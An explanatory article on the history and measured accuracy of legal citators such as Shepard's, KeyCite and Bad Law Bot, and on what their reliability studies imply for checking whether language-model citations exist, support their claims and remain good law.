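# Lessons from legal citator reliability studies for verifying model attributions

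## Citators, model citations and the questions a check can answer

A legal citator is a service that lists the later documents citing a court case and labels how they treat it, for example whether a later court followed, doubted or overruled it. American lawyers have used citators since the nineteenth century, and law librarians have spent decades measuring how often the labels are wrong. Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, now attach citations to their answers, and developers are building software to check those citations. An attribution here is a model's statement, usually a citation, that a source supports a claim. Attributions can be wrong in several ways, and the legal profession's experience with citators applies mostly to one that tests of language models seldom cover.

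### Why a lawyer must know what became of a case

American judges work under *stare decisis*, the doctrine that they should adhere to precedent, meaning the rulings in earlier cases. How much a precedent counts depends on which court made it and which court is considering it. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) describes how this works in state and federal courts. State appellate judges must sometimes follow the precedents of their own state, but a ruling from another state is only persuasive, so they may consider it and decide differently. On constitutional questions, they defer to the United States Supreme Court. Federal trial judges interpreting federal law look to the Supreme Court and the appeals court for their own region, or circuit. Rulings from other circuits are at most persuasive.

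When a court overrules a precedent, it declares that the earlier ruling no longer states the law. According to *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law* (Ogden, 1993), a history of citation indexes, the US Supreme Court first overruled one of its own decisions in 1810, discarding a two-year-old ruling by Chief Justice John Marshall. Britain's House of Lords gave itself the same power only in 1966. American judges also freely limited, doubted and questioned earlier rulings, and by 1871 one commentator estimated that about six thousand American and English cases had been overruled or doubted.

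A higher court reverses a judgment on appeal in the same lawsuit, whereas a court overrules a precedent in a different lawsuit between different parties, perhaps decades later. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had kept presidents from removing members of independent agencies at will. A lower court had cited that decision the previous summer when it held the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member unlawful, as NPR reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A lawyer who made the same argument in July 2026 would have been relying on an overruled precedent, even though the text of the 1935 opinion had not changed.

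Lawyers call a case "good law" if it still holds, which depends on the court and the point of law. A Texas decision still binds in Texas even if an Ohio court rejects its reasoning.

### From Greenleaf's table to BCite

Simon Greenleaf, a young lawyer in Gray, Maine, once relied on an English decision in court, and the court told him it had been overruled. He set out to list every such case he could find. Joseph Story, the Supreme Court justice whose circuit included Maine, sent him additions and urged him to record how far each case had been undermined, because courts often weakened a ruling or rejected it on one point without overruling it entirely. Greenleaf's book came out in 1821 with about 600 entries. An early reviewer complained that it omitted at least 400 cases that belonged in it, according to the Library of Congress's *Simon Greenleaf and the First American Legal Citation Index*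 (2022). This may be the first published estimate of a citator's omissions.

Samuel Linn, who indexed Pennsylvania's cases in 1857, gave the clearest account of why people need a citator. A reader can use the citations in an opinion to trace a legal principle backwards but not forwards, because, in Linn's words, "no case can refer to future cases which then have no existence." To trace it forwards, someone has to read the later cases and compile a list from them.

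Frank Shepard, a law-book salesman in Chicago, turned the list into a lasting business. The company dates his first index, for Illinois, to 1873, but Ogden found evidence for 1875. He printed columns of volume and page numbers on gummed paper, and an office boy cut them up and pasted them into the margins of the case reports. The columns did not show how a later court had treated the case, so the lawyer had to look up every entry. Rival indexes had offered more, and Ogden judges the early product mediocre. She credits its survival to its uniform format and regular supplements, which its competitors mostly failed to provide. Reviewers did not notice letters beside the entries until around 1903. The letters showed that a court had criticized, distinguished, followed or overruled the case. Story had proposed such a scheme in 1818.

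Auto-Cite, the first online citation system, reached subscribers of the research service LEXIS in 1975, and LEXIS's rival Westlaw put Shepard's online in 1980. Westlaw's publisher introduced its own citator, KeyCite, at the law librarians' annual meeting in 1997, according to Legal Current's *AALL Milestone Moments* (2022). Bloomberg Law opened in December 2009 with a citator now called BCite, which LawNext's *Bloomberg Law Releases Next Version of Its Research Platform* (2011) described as a rival to Shepard's and KeyCite. All three now summarize a case's later treatment with a colored symbol, or flag.

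Shepard's also shaped the indexing of science. Klemp-Skirvin recounts in *Shepardizing citation research* that Eugene Garfield was struggling to design the Science Citation Index, which he launched in 1964, when a former Shepard's executive pointed him to the legal volumes. Scientific indexing adopted the list of citing documents but not the judgments about how they treated the earlier work. Kirschenfeld observed in 2016 that medical indexes still included no judgments of negative treatment, meaning treatment that limits, doubts or cancels the earlier work.

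### Three ways a model produces a citation

A language model can cite from memory, generating the reference from patterns learned in training without consulting any document. It can also cite documents that a search system fetches before it starts writing (retrieval-augmented generation), or write the answer first and then search for sources that fit it. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, sorted 134 papers along these lines. They counted 25 approaches that relied on memory and 126 that used outside documents. Of the latter, 58% retrieved before writing and 18% searched afterwards. Most of the others used documents supplied by the user, and a few let the model decide when to search while it was answering. The survey covers research found up to February 2025, so its shares are weak evidence about the products people use now.

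How a model produces a citation affects which errors a checker is likely to find. A model citing from memory can produce a plausible reference to a case that no court decided. If it copies references faithfully from retrieved documents, those documents exist, but the model may still misread them. If it writes a sentence first and then searches for a source, the search may return a document that resembles the sentence without supporting it.

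Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared adding citations while writing an answer with adding them afterwards, mostly using a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Two library specialists graded samples of the output. They found that every claim was backed by its cited source in 78% of answers when the system added citations afterwards, and in 69% when it cited as it wrote. They marked 37% and 41%, respectively, for "citation hallucination". The graders counted real sources outside the test collection as well as made-up ones, so neither figure measures how often the system invented a source.

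None of the routes protects against citing an overruled case. A search system that retrieves *Humphrey's Executor* returns the 1935 text, which has not changed since the case was good law.

### Existence, support and standing

Suppose a model, asked about rented housing, writes, "A landlord who does not itemize deductions within thirty days forfeits the right to keep any of the deposit. *Harlan v. Reed* (1988)." The full citation gives a volume, a page and the name of a state's supreme court. The case and its history below are invented for this example.

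The existence check determines whether the source is real and correctly identified. The checker opens the volume at the cited page and finds *Harlan v. Reed*, decided by the cited court in the cited year. If the page had held a tax dispute instead, or the volume had ended before that page, the citation would have failed this check.

The support check compares the source with the claim. In *Harlan*, the landlord sent the list on day forty-five, and the court held that missing the thirty-day limit forfeited the whole deposit. The citation passes this check too. It would have failed if that statement had come from a dissenting judge, or if the court had limited the rule to landlords who acted in bad faith.

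The standing check covers what has happened to the case since it was decided. In 2009 the same court decided *Ortega v. Milne*, overruled *Harlan* and allowed late landlords to keep whatever they could prove the tenant owed. The model's sentence cites a real case and reports it accurately, but it is now wrong about the law. Rereading *Harlan* would never reveal the problem, which is Linn's point about future cases. The standing check therefore needs a document that the citation does not mention.

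It also needs the claim. If *Ortega* had overruled *Harlan* only on the interest owed on deposits, a red flag on *Harlan* would be fair, but the model's sentence would still be sound. Greenleaf's reviewer raised this problem in 1822, writing that the book's one great fault was that it did not always note which point a later court had rejected. The claim's wording matters too, since "In 1988 the court held that a late landlord forfeits the deposit" remains historically true after *Ortega*. A legislature might also have changed the deposit rule by statute without any later opinion citing *Harlan*, in which case a list of citing cases would not show the change.

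Citators and tests of model citations therefore mostly address different questions. A citator checks standing, meaning whether a case is still good law. It assumes the case exists and is not given the lawyer's sentence. Research on model citations concentrates on support, meaning whether the source backs the claim. Schreieder and colleagues collected 300 evaluation metrics and grouped them under seven headings: attribution, citation, correctness, linguistic quality, preservation of the original text, relevance and retrieval. No heading covers whether a source is still valid. A test of correctness might catch an outdated rule by accident, if whoever wrote the answer key knew the current law. The specialists who graded for Saxena and colleagues likewise judged support and, roughly, existence.

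A few studies do ask models the standing question. One task in *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) gave models the text of an overruling opinion and asked which earlier case it had overruled. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models the paragraphs in which a later court discussed an earlier case and asked them to name the treatment. A lawyer who starts with *Harlan* has to find out that *Ortega* exists. Neither study tests this step, because both give the model text from the later opinion.

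This mismatch limits what carries over from law. LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* summarizes a study by Paul Hellyer in which the three big citators disagreed about whether treatment was negative in 85% of a sample of 357 citing relationships, each pairing an earlier case with a later case that cites it. The result is evidence of how hard it is to judge a case's standing, and shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often a model's source fails to support its claim.

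### Counting a checker's errors

Researchers score a checker by comparing its warnings with reference labels, the answers they treat as correct, which usually come from human experts. Demir and Canbaz took their labels from Hellyer's annotations and ended up with 239 citing relationships. In 30 of these, the earlier case is labeled "invalidated", which covers overruling and closely related treatment. The counts below follow from their published scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model.

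| | Label: invalidated | Label: not invalidated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answered "invalidated" | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Model gave another answer | 9 | 205 | 214 |
| Total | 30 | 209 | 239 |

Recall is the share of real problems that the checker finds, here 21 of 30, or 70%. Precision is the share of its warnings that are right, here 21 of 25, or 84%. Low recall leaves bad citations in the brief, while low precision makes the lawyer spend time reading cases that turn out to be fine. The recall figure slightly understates the model's performance, because some relationships carried two acceptable labels and the model could give only one.

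Plain agreement with the labels looks much better, at 226 of 239, or 95%. But a useless tool that never warned anybody would agree 87% of the time, simply because most of the cases were not invalidated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance from how often each side uses each answer, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₑ is (25/239 × 30/239) + (214/239 × 209/239), or about 0.80, and κ is about 0.73. The tool that never warns scores exactly 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

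Kappa can also measure agreement between two human labelers, which shows how far to trust the reference labels. The two specialists in Saxena and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.873, which is high, but they still disagreed on some answers. Demir and Canbaz dealt with such cases by excluding relationships that Hellyer had marked as ambiguous. This makes the labels cleaner but the test easier than a lawyer's ordinary work.

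The two fields use terms differently. A well-known 2000 comparison of Shepard's and KeyCite used "accuracy" for whether a service finds all the opinions that damage a case, which Kirschenfeld pointed out is closer to recall. Saxena and colleagues use precision for the share of a model's citations that are correct, and recall for the share of the expected sources that the model cites. A system could do well on both measures and still be poor at detecting bad citations.

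Recall also has a weakness that no formula can fix, because measuring it requires someone to have found all the real problems first. Hellyer's sample contained only relationships that at least one of the three citators had marked as negative. An overruling that all three had missed could not be among the 30, so the model's 70% is a share of only the problems that at least one citator had caught.

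## How a citator turns court opinions into warning flags

To produce a warning flag, a citator service collects new opinions, finds the citations in them, links each citation to the earlier case it refers to, reads the passage around it and chooses a label for how the new opinion treats that case. It then reduces all of a case's labels to one symbol. A mistake at any step can leave an overruled case looking valid, and a lawyer who sees only the symbol can't tell which step failed. The commercial publishers disclose little about how they do this work. Free Law Project, a nonprofit building an open-source citator, has described its methods in more detail.

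### Collecting opinions and finding the citations

A citator works from the text of new opinions, which courts send to publishers electronically. LexisNexis, which owns Shepard's, wrote in 2015 that cases arrived every 15 minutes and that it added Shepard's analysis an average of 48 to 72 hours after a case went online. An overruling opinion could therefore be online for two or three days before Shepard's flagged the case it overruled. Gaps in coverage last longer than these delays. Songer (1988), in *Case Selection in Judicial Impact Research*, noted that Shepard's left out unpublished opinions, which are not included in the regular series of court reports.

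Once an opinion is in the database, the service has to find every citation it makes to another case. Gao uses *Miranda v. Arizona* to show why this is hard in *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*. A full citation, such as *Miranda v. Arizona*, 384 U.S. 436, gives the names, volume and page. After that, a judge may write only "in *Miranda*", or use *supra* ("above") to point back to the full citation, or use *id.* ("the same") for the source just cited. Free Law Project's program Eyecite returns the exact position of each citation in an opinion. An *id.* contains no name, so a program that misses the citation before it may attach the judge's comment to the wrong case.

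In the 1980s Shepard's listed a later opinion only if that opinion gave the full citation. Political scientists nevertheless used the lists to choose cases for studies of whether lower courts obeyed the Supreme Court. Songer tested this practice by examining the impact of two Supreme Court decisions on three state supreme courts. The test depends on the difference between the cases that cite a precedent and the cases that it governs. One state court opinion might mention "the *Miranda* decision" without a volume and page. Another might say that a defendant had waived "all rights guaranteed by recent decisions of the Supreme Court" and name no decision. Shepard's would have listed neither opinion. A modern program can find the short name in the first, but the second contains no citation to find, even though *Miranda* controls the result.

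### Linking a citation to the right case

The citator next matches each string of names and numbers to one earlier case, which creates the citing relationship that will carry the label. Citeblog's *Shepard's Citations* describes how the match can fail. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit decided *Curvin v. Colvin* on February 11, 2015, but the case did not receive its permanent citation, 778 F.3d 645, until a month and a half later. In the meantime, trial courts in the circuit cited it at least eight times, using its docket number and date or a number from a commercial database. A search for the permanent citation would miss all of these. To catch them, a citator has to record that these numbers belong to the same case.

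A name may not identify the case either, because many cases have similar names. For example, the same appeals court had decided another case involving Colvin in 2014. Gao reports that Free Law Project gave its language models every way an opinion might refer to the case. It also had the models repeat the key case names throughout their analysis so that they would not switch to a similar case.

### Reading the passage

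Once the two cases are linked, an editor or a program has to work out what the later court did to the earlier case. LexisNexis states that its attorney-editors read each new case for its effect on any law it cites. Free Law Project gives a language model only the six sentences on either side of the citation and the type of opinion. The type matters because a dissenting judge's statement that a precedent is dead does not overrule it. Gao adds that a dissent or a concurrence (a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result) can help explain a majority opinion that is vague about its effect on a precedent.

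A fixed window fails when the decisive sentence lies outside it, for example in a conclusion ten pages later. The reader can also pick the wrong case when a paragraph discusses several and rejects only one. Demir and Canbaz found a language model attaching a court's action to the wrong case even though they had told it to consider only one.

Sometimes a court never uses the word "overruled," and an editor has to interpret what it wrote. In *Introduction to Online Legal Research (Westlaw and Lexis)*, a course at the UMKC School of Law, Callister sends students to *Davis v. Beason*, an 1890 Supreme Court case with 540 citing references in Shepard's. Shepard's lists *Davis* as overruled by *Romer v. Evans* (1996). But *Romer* contains no precise language of overruling, only a remark about *Davis* "to the extent that" it had held a particular thing. A search for "overruled" would have found nothing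 there, so an editor had to decide that the remark amounted to an overruling.

### Three vocabularies for the same events

Shepard's editors choose from a fixed list of phrases, each with a published definition and a place in a ranking. Kirschenfeld sets out four. "Distinguished" means the later case has different facts or requires a different application of the law. "Criticized" means the later opinion disagrees with the earlier case's reasoning or result, although the later court may have no power to change the earlier case's force. "Questioned" means the later opinion doubts whether the earlier case is still valid because of a later development, such as a decision by another court or a new statute. "Overruled in part" means the same court has expressly cancelled one or more parts of the decision.

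KeyCite's phrases stay closer to the words of the opinions. They include "declined to follow", "disagreed with", "called into doubt" and "not followed as dicta". *Dicta* are remarks that a court did not need for its decision. This wording can preserve useful detail, since "not followed as dicta" includes the later court's reason for not following the remark. But Westlaw did not define the phrases, so Kirschenfeld had to write his own definitions, with the help of two dictionaries, to check whether KeyCite had applied them correctly.

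The definitions mattered in *Brandenburger v. Thompson*, an appeals court ruling that accepted the "private attorney general" theory, under which some winning plaintiffs could recover their legal fees. A trial court in Ohio later listed *Brandenburger* among several decisions that had accepted the theory, then noted that the Supreme Court had since disapproved it. KeyCite recorded "disagreed with" and Shepard's recorded "questioned". Kirschenfeld accepted only the Shepard's label, because the Ohio court had reported the Supreme Court's disapproval without expressing any disagreement of its own.

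Kirschenfeld's case-by-case judgments suggest that KeyCite phrases don't always have equivalents in Shepard's. In three cases KeyCite used "declined to follow" where Shepard's used "questioned". After reading the opinions, he found both labels accurate in one case, only Shepard's accurate in another, and only KeyCite's accurate in the third. A table for converting one service's labels into the other's would have preserved some of these errors. His overall accuracy scores come from only 17 cases, which he assessed alone.

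Fastcase, a cheaper research service, took a different approach with a program called Bad Law Bot, which searched opinions for standard phrases listed in the *Bluebook*, the main American manual of legal citation, such as "overruled on other grounds". Judges add these phrases when they cite a case with a damaged history. Bad Law Bot could therefore flag an overruled case only after a judge in a third case had described the overruling. It copied that description rather than interpreting the overruling opinion itself.

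By 2013 Bad Law Bot had marked 44,624 cases as negative. Fastcase staff looked up 3,800 of them in KeyCite and found red flags on 3,465, yellow flags on 227 and no flag on 108. If KeyCite's red flags are right, something serious had happened to 91% of those 3,800 cases. Staff checked only cases that Bad Law Bot had already marked, so the comparison doesn't measure how many it missed. Fastcase's cofounder Ed Walters told LawNext that the vast majority of overturned cases never get a later citation that notes the fact. The method could therefore have high precision but poor recall. Another company, Casetext, built a citator called SmartCite on a similar principle. It gave a case a yellow flag when a later judge cited the case after a signal of disagreement such as "but see" or "contra".

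### One case, three descriptions

*Mulhall v. Advance Security*, a 1994 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, shows how these differences affect lawyers. Kirschenfeld recorded how each service displayed the case in early 2015. The numbers in the second row are volume and page references to federal trial court opinions.

| | KeyCite | Shepard's | Bad Law Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
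| Negative citing cases listed | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Top negative citing case | 787 F. Supp. 2d 961 | 787 F. Supp. 2d 961 | 767 F. Supp. 2d 1233 |
| Description | Declined to follow | Criticized | Overruled on other grounds |
| Symbol | Yellow flag | Yellow triangle | None recorded |

KeyCite and Shepard's described the same trial court opinion, and Kirschenfeld judged both descriptions accurate, since a court can both disagree with a case and decline to follow it. Neither description means that *Mulhall* had lost its authority, because a trial court cannot overrule an appeals court.

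Bad Law Bot took its phrase from a different trial court opinion. That opinion cited a footnote in *Mulhall* and added that the Eleventh Circuit had overruled the case on other grounds in footnote 52 of *Manders v. Lee* (2003). The trial judge was therefore describing how the appeals court had treated its own precedent, and wrote "on other grounds" to indicate that *Manders* had rejected a different point from the one being cited. The overruling would still be a problem for a lawyer who wanted to rely on the rejected point.

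Shepard's gives its red symbol to a case that a court has overruled in part. The yellow triangle therefore suggests that Shepard's editors had not recorded *Manders* as overruling *Mulhall*. They may have missed the footnote or thought it had less effect than the later trial judge believed. The crudest of the three systems pointed to the most serious event in the record, but only because a judge had happened to mention it.

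### From many labels to one symbol

In the last step, the citator reduces all the labels attached to a case to one flag. *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research* (Hay, 2024) lists the Shepard's symbols in order. The first is a red symbol for strong negative treatment, such as overruling or reversal. It is followed by "questioned", a yellow triangle for possible negative treatment such as limiting or criticizing, and then symbols for positive treatment, neutral treatment and citations without analysis. On Westlaw, a red flag means that a document is no longer good law for at least one point of law, and a yellow flag means that it has received some negative treatment. Under both schemes, one overruling outweighs any number of later courts that followed the case.

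Much of the information is lost at this step. Kirschenfeld examined 116 cases that had yellow KeyCite flags because of opinions in separate lawsuits, and found that the flag represented 18 different phrases. "Distinguished", which may mean only that the later case had different facts, got the same flag as "called into doubt". Shepard's middle symbols were more informative. Of the 37 cases in the same group with a yellow triangle, 35 were either "criticized" or "distinguished", and all 20 with an orange symbol were "questioned". The red symbol was less specific, representing 15 phrases across 52 cases, partly because the Shepard's reports included appeals and other later stages of the same lawsuit.

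The flag also applies to a whole opinion, but LexisNexis tells customers in *Experienced perspectives. Good law made simple* that cases are rarely overruled on every point of law at once. In an example from LexisNexis, *United States v. Howze* overruled *United States v. Lee* in part and followed it on a different point. A red symbol on *Lee* would be correct but would still mislead a lawyer who cited the part that *Howze* followed.

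Both publishers provide more detail than the symbol alone. Shepard's tracks citations to each headnote, an editor's short statement of one point of law in the opinion. Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Edge* describes a red-striped flag, "Overruled in Part", meant to identify which point is invalid. The lawyer still has to decide which point the argument depends on.

### What editors do and what software does

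Hay credits Shepard's reliability to attorney-editors and a "strict 29-step editorial process". Many of the steps on LexisNexis's own list have little to do with treatment, such as adjusting text formatting, correcting spelling and asking courts to approve substantive corrections. The company also samples and audits its editors' work. LexisNexis's *Shepard's Citation Guide Part 1 History* mentions that the editors have "a little help from technology". But the number of steps does not show how often two editors would choose the same phrase for the same passage, which is what a user would want to know.

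Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, has also emphasized its staff. Legal Current's *The Westlaw editorial process for case law* describes KeyCite analysts who review many decisions each year. The law librarian Susan Nevelow Mart still assumed that an algorithm probably generated KeyCite's phrases, while people applied the ones in Shepard's. Kirschenfeld cautioned that this was only an impression from her data.

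The most specific account comes from vLex, which merged with Fastcase and replaced Bad Law Bot's approach with a new citator called Cert. LawNext reports that vLex's software could label about 60% of the relationships between cases with enough confidence for the company to accept the result. Editors had to handle the other 40%, and a team in Virginia spent two years reviewing more than 700,000 references one by one. The 60% is the share of the work vLex trusted to software, not an accuracy rate. A rival startup, Paxton AI, decided it could do without editors.

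### Changes in the law that leave no label

Every step so far depends on a later opinion that cites the earlier case, so the process fails when the law changes and no opinion says how the change affects that case. Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Tip of the Week Checking Cases with KeyCite* explains the usual pattern. Case A relies on an older Case B for a point of law, and Case C then overrules Case B without mentioning Case A. The citator flags Case B but not Case A, even though Case A has lost its support.

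In *Weiss v. Lonnquist* (2013), an attorney dismissed by a law firm sued for wrongful discharge. The Washington Court of Appeals held that she could not bring the claim because she had another effective remedy, a complaint to the bar association about her boss. Gallagher Law Library's *Overruling Risk* (2018) points out that a later decision overruled a case on which *Weiss* relied.

Legislatures can also undermine a case. Congress, for example, can override a Supreme Court decision about a statute by amending the statute. *Communication Breakdown* (2020) reports that Westlaw and Lexis generally do not expect their coders to assess what a new statute does to old cases, so they wait until a court says that the statute has superseded the decision. On average, more than four years pass before an overridden precedent gets any flag. Westlaw also reserves its red flag for changes announced by a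 court at the same level or higher, so an overridden Supreme Court decision gets one only if the Supreme Court acknowledges the override. Only about 20% of these decisions have a red flag on Westlaw.

When Congress overrides a court's reading of a statute and openly denounces it as wrong, a flag often appears within months. If the override is an update or clarification, perhaps buried in a large reform of bankruptcy or tax law, the flag often takes several years and may never come.

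The article calls overridden decisions that courts keep citing "shadow precedents". Its author and Brian Broughman compared Supreme Court decisions that the Court later overruled, decisions that Congress overrode, and similar decisions that neither changed. For each decision, they counted yearly "net citations" (positive and neutral citations minus negative ones) and divided each count by the yearly average before the change. They left out the year of the change and the next two years because a new statute usually applies only to later events, so courts may properly use the old rule in disputes already under way. Net citations fell quickly for overruled decisions but declined about as slowly for overridden decisions as for unchanged ones. Even after ten years, courts still widely cited most of the overridden decisions as controlling.

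Counts can't prove that any particular citation was a mistake, but the author also read cases decided after Congress broadened the legal definition of disability in 2008. Some courts applied the old Supreme Court rulings as if the amendment did not exist. Others knew that the amendment had displaced those rulings, yet followed appeals court decisions built on them. A prompt flag might have helped the courts that missed the amendment, but it would have helped less where courts knew about it and misjudged its reach.

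### Warnings for cases that rest on overruled authority

The publishers now try to catch the pattern in *Weiss*. Westlaw introduced KeyCite Overruling Risk in 2018. *Westlaw Edge AI Features Demo* (2019) explains that the feature uses language processing and machine learning to find cases that an overruling may have implicitly undermined. An orange icon appears beside each of these cases. Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite Overruling Risk* adds that orange brackets mark the paragraphs most at risk.

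Shepard's has a similar "At Risk" signal. According to LexisNexis (2025), the signal appears on a case that cited another case, positively or neutrally, for a point of law that a third case later overruled or abrogated. By that description, a new statute would not trigger the warning until a court had acted on it. A case with the warning may still be good law, since the court that decided it may have had independent reasons for its decision. LexisNexis has added the signal to its search results and its AI assistant, with a short explanation of why it appears.

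Earlier mistakes can also make these warnings wrong. If an editor labels an overruling as "distinguished", the overruled case gets too mild a flag, and the cases that relied on it may get no orange warning. A Jotwell review of Paul Hellyer's comparison of the three big citators notes that he traced how one wrong label can produce errors in other citing relationships. Courts can pass on errors too. *Communication Breakdown* found several cases in which one court misdescribed the effect of an override and other courts cited and followed its reasoning. A citator that classified those later opinions correctly would label the mistaken one "followed", a positive treatment.

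## What studies of citator accuracy found

Researchers have measured citator errors since the 1970s and reported rates from about 1% to more than two-thirds. The rates vary mostly because researchers counted different things. Some looked for wrong page numbers and misspelled names, others looked for labels that a careful reader would reject, and a few examined only citations that already carried a warning. A rate is hard to interpret without knowing the study's sample and scoring rule.

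### A typewriter terminal in the courthouse

In 1974 the Federal Judicial Center, a research body serving the US federal courts, installed a typewriter terminal in the Washington courthouse and linked it by telephone to a vendor's database of federal cases. Sager (1977) evaluated the system in *An Evaluation of the Application of a Computerized Citation-Checking System*. A user typed a volume and page number, and the terminal printed the case's name, year, history on appeal and any later case that had overruled it, usually within ten seconds. If the user typed 352 US 5, it printed a notice that no case starts on that page, which lies inside *Mesarosh v. United States*. The system thus checked whether a cited case existed and, at a basic level, whether it was still good law. It left out later cases that merely criticized, followed, explained or distinguished the one being checked.

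In the summer of 1976, a hired researcher took 30 published opinions from three federal appeals courts and one trial court. She looked up their 365 citations in the computerized system and in the printed Shepard's volumes. All three sources agreed on 258 of them. The totals below add up Sager's counts for the four courts.

| Source | Errors | Incomplete histories |
|---|---|---|
| The published opinions themselves | 25 | 72 |
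| Computerized system | 4 | 26 |
| Printed Shepard's | 6 | 19 |

The judges' opinions were the least accurate source, and the computerized system had an error rate of about 1%. Sager thought the count of incomplete histories made Shepard's look better than it was, because Shepard's often recorded a later stage of a lawsuit only as "same case", without indicating what the higher court had done. In *The Great Citator Debate*, Szymczak (1999) described Lexis software that still used "the same case" for a trial decision that the Supreme Court had vacated. Users had to look up the appeals court's decision separately to find out what had happened.

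One of Sager's scoring rules helps explain the low error rate. Sager did not count an error if Shepard's listed a case as questioned and the computerized system did not show it as disapproved. The total therefore excluded disagreements about treatment, which are the main subject of the later studies.

Law clerks also filled in 125 reports covering 1,442 citations that they had checked at the terminal. The system's version differed from theirs 106 times. In eight of these, or about one in every 180 citations checked, a court had overruled, vacated or reversed the cited case. The clerks noticed only two outright errors in the system's data, plus four missing notes that the Supreme Court had declined to hear an appeal.

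The clerks noticed two errors in 1,442 citations, about an eighth of the rate the researcher found in the same system. They probably noticed an error only when it conflicted with something they had already written, whereas she compared three sources line by line. User complaints are therefore a poor way to estimate how often a checker is wrong.

Sager estimated that each computerized check cost 57 cents and saved 26 cents' worth of a clerk's time, so the courts would have had to justify buying the system by its accuracy.

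### Shepard's against KeyCite

When KeyCite appeared in 1997, librarians could compare two national citators for the first time in years, and they started with how many citing references each returned. In 1998 Fred Shapiro, a law librarian at Yale, ran the same recent cases through both services. KeyCite returned significantly more references, mainly because it included unpublished decisions and law review articles, according to *New Shepard's vs. KeyCite* (Liebert, 1999). In March 1999 Shepard's released an online version that drew on the whole Lexis database, and Liebert, a librarian at the University of Texas, suspected that KeyCite's lead had shrunk or disappeared.

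A list with dozens more law review articles may help with research, but it is no safer to rely on if it omits the one opinion that overruled the case. Shapiro also concluded that KeyCite was more up to date, but he gave that subject only one paragraph.

Liebert wrote in mid-1999 that no independent study had yet focused on accuracy. Sales staff could always find mistakes in the other company's database, but that proved little. Liebert expected both services to do well because it was "not terribly difficult" to tell whether a later court had reversed or overruled a case, though judging milder treatment would be harder.

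The vendors had begun arguing in public about their methods. At a debate in Brooklyn in May 1999, moderated by Szymczak, Dan Dabney of Westlaw's publisher denied that an algorithm wrote KeyCite's analysis. He told the librarians that editors read every case and tried to record its effect on cases from other lawsuits within 24 to 48 hours, though this could take three or four days for important decisions or during busy periods. The company did use a program to move opinions with probable negative treatment to the top of the editors' lists, and it was right about half the time.

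A program that is often wrong can still help editors find urgent work, though Szymczak couldn't see how. Suppose one new opinion in twenty damages an earlier case, but half of those at the top of the program's list do. The editors would then reach most of the urgent work much sooner. Such a program speeds up the warnings without making them less accurate, as long as the editors still read the rest.

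William Taylor, a librarian at Georgetown, published a study in 2000 comparing the completeness, currency and accuracy of Shepard's and KeyCite. His measure of accuracy was close to recall. He separated "related" opinions, which are later stages of the same lawsuit such as appeals and rehearings, from "unrelated" ones in other lawsuits. Related opinions should be easier to catch because they usually share parties or a docket number with the earlier decision, so a service can find them by matching records. To catch an overruling in an unrelated lawsuit, a person or program has to understand the later opinion.

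Demir and Canbaz say that Taylor's study and Hellyer's later one revealed significant rates of error and inconsistency. Kirschenfeld concludes from Taylor's and similar older comparisons that each service had its own strengths and weaknesses and that a careful researcher should consult both. Consulting both helps only to the extent that the two services make different mistakes.

Jane Morris and Dabney each answered Taylor in the same journal on behalf of the vendors. Their responses put both sides of the argument about KeyCite's quality on record, but the vendors had products to defend.

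### A favorable verdict from political science

Political scientists wanted to use Shepard's to measure how the law changes over time, since it already recorded how thousands of opinions had treated earlier ones. But they didn't know whether they could trust it. *Measuring Legal Change* (Spriggs and Hansford, 2000) tested this by recoding Shepard's labels.

They asked about reliability in the sense used by researchers who code texts. A coding system is reliable if different people who apply its rules to the same opinion choose the same label, and valid if the label captures what the researcher wants to study. A reliable system can still lack validity. If the rules required editors to record "followed" whenever a judge quoted an earlier case approvingly, the editors might agree perfectly, but the label would not distinguish a judge who relied on the case from one who quoted it in passing.

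Spriggs and Hansford found Shepard's coding of treatment "quite reliable", though reliability varied notably between categories. They also identified features of Shepard's that could make it a poor measure of legal change, but concluded that it could still be a highly appropriate data source for scholars who kept those problems in mind. This is the most favorable independent assessment of a citator's labels, and it seems hard to reconcile with what law librarians reported over the next two decades.

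### Two lists with little in common

In a 2013 study, Susan Nevelow Mart and her team compared the citing cases that Shepard's and KeyCite listed under the headnotes of 90 cases. Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), which announced a rival citator, gives her main figures. Only 33% of the results overlapped. Of Shepard's results, 42% were relevant and missing from KeyCite's. The corresponding figure for KeyCite was 31%.

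These figures measure the overlap between lists of later cases of every kind, including those that simply followed the earlier one, so they are not error rates for warnings. The lists also depended on how each publisher had divided an opinion into headnotes. Two publishers that split the same opinion into different points of law will attach different later cases to each point, and both may have done so sensibly. The low overlap does show that a lawyer who uses only one service to find supporting cases will miss many relevant ones. Mart recommended using several research sources, so that one would supply what another lacked.

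Kirschenfeld's 2016 study dealt more directly with the standing of cases. Shepard's listed no negative treatment for seven (6%) of his 116 cases with yellow KeyCite flags. He also compared the most negative citing case in each service, and the two matched for only 31 of the cases (27%).

He warned against treating that 27% as a measure of reliability. Only KeyCite named a most negative case, so for Shepard's he used the first entry in the most severe group. If five courts had criticized a case in similar terms, the services could easily put different decisions at the top without either being wrong. He had also left out appeals and other stages of the same lawsuit, where he expected the services to agree more often.

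The services used the same phrase in 12 of the 31 matching pairs, always "distinguished", and nearly identical wording in two more. Kirschenfeld read the opinions to grade the other 17 pairs, which had different labels. Shepard's was accurate in 11 (65%) and KeyCite in 9 (53%). He accepted both labels in five pairs, only the Shepard's label in six, only the KeyCite label in four, and neither in two.

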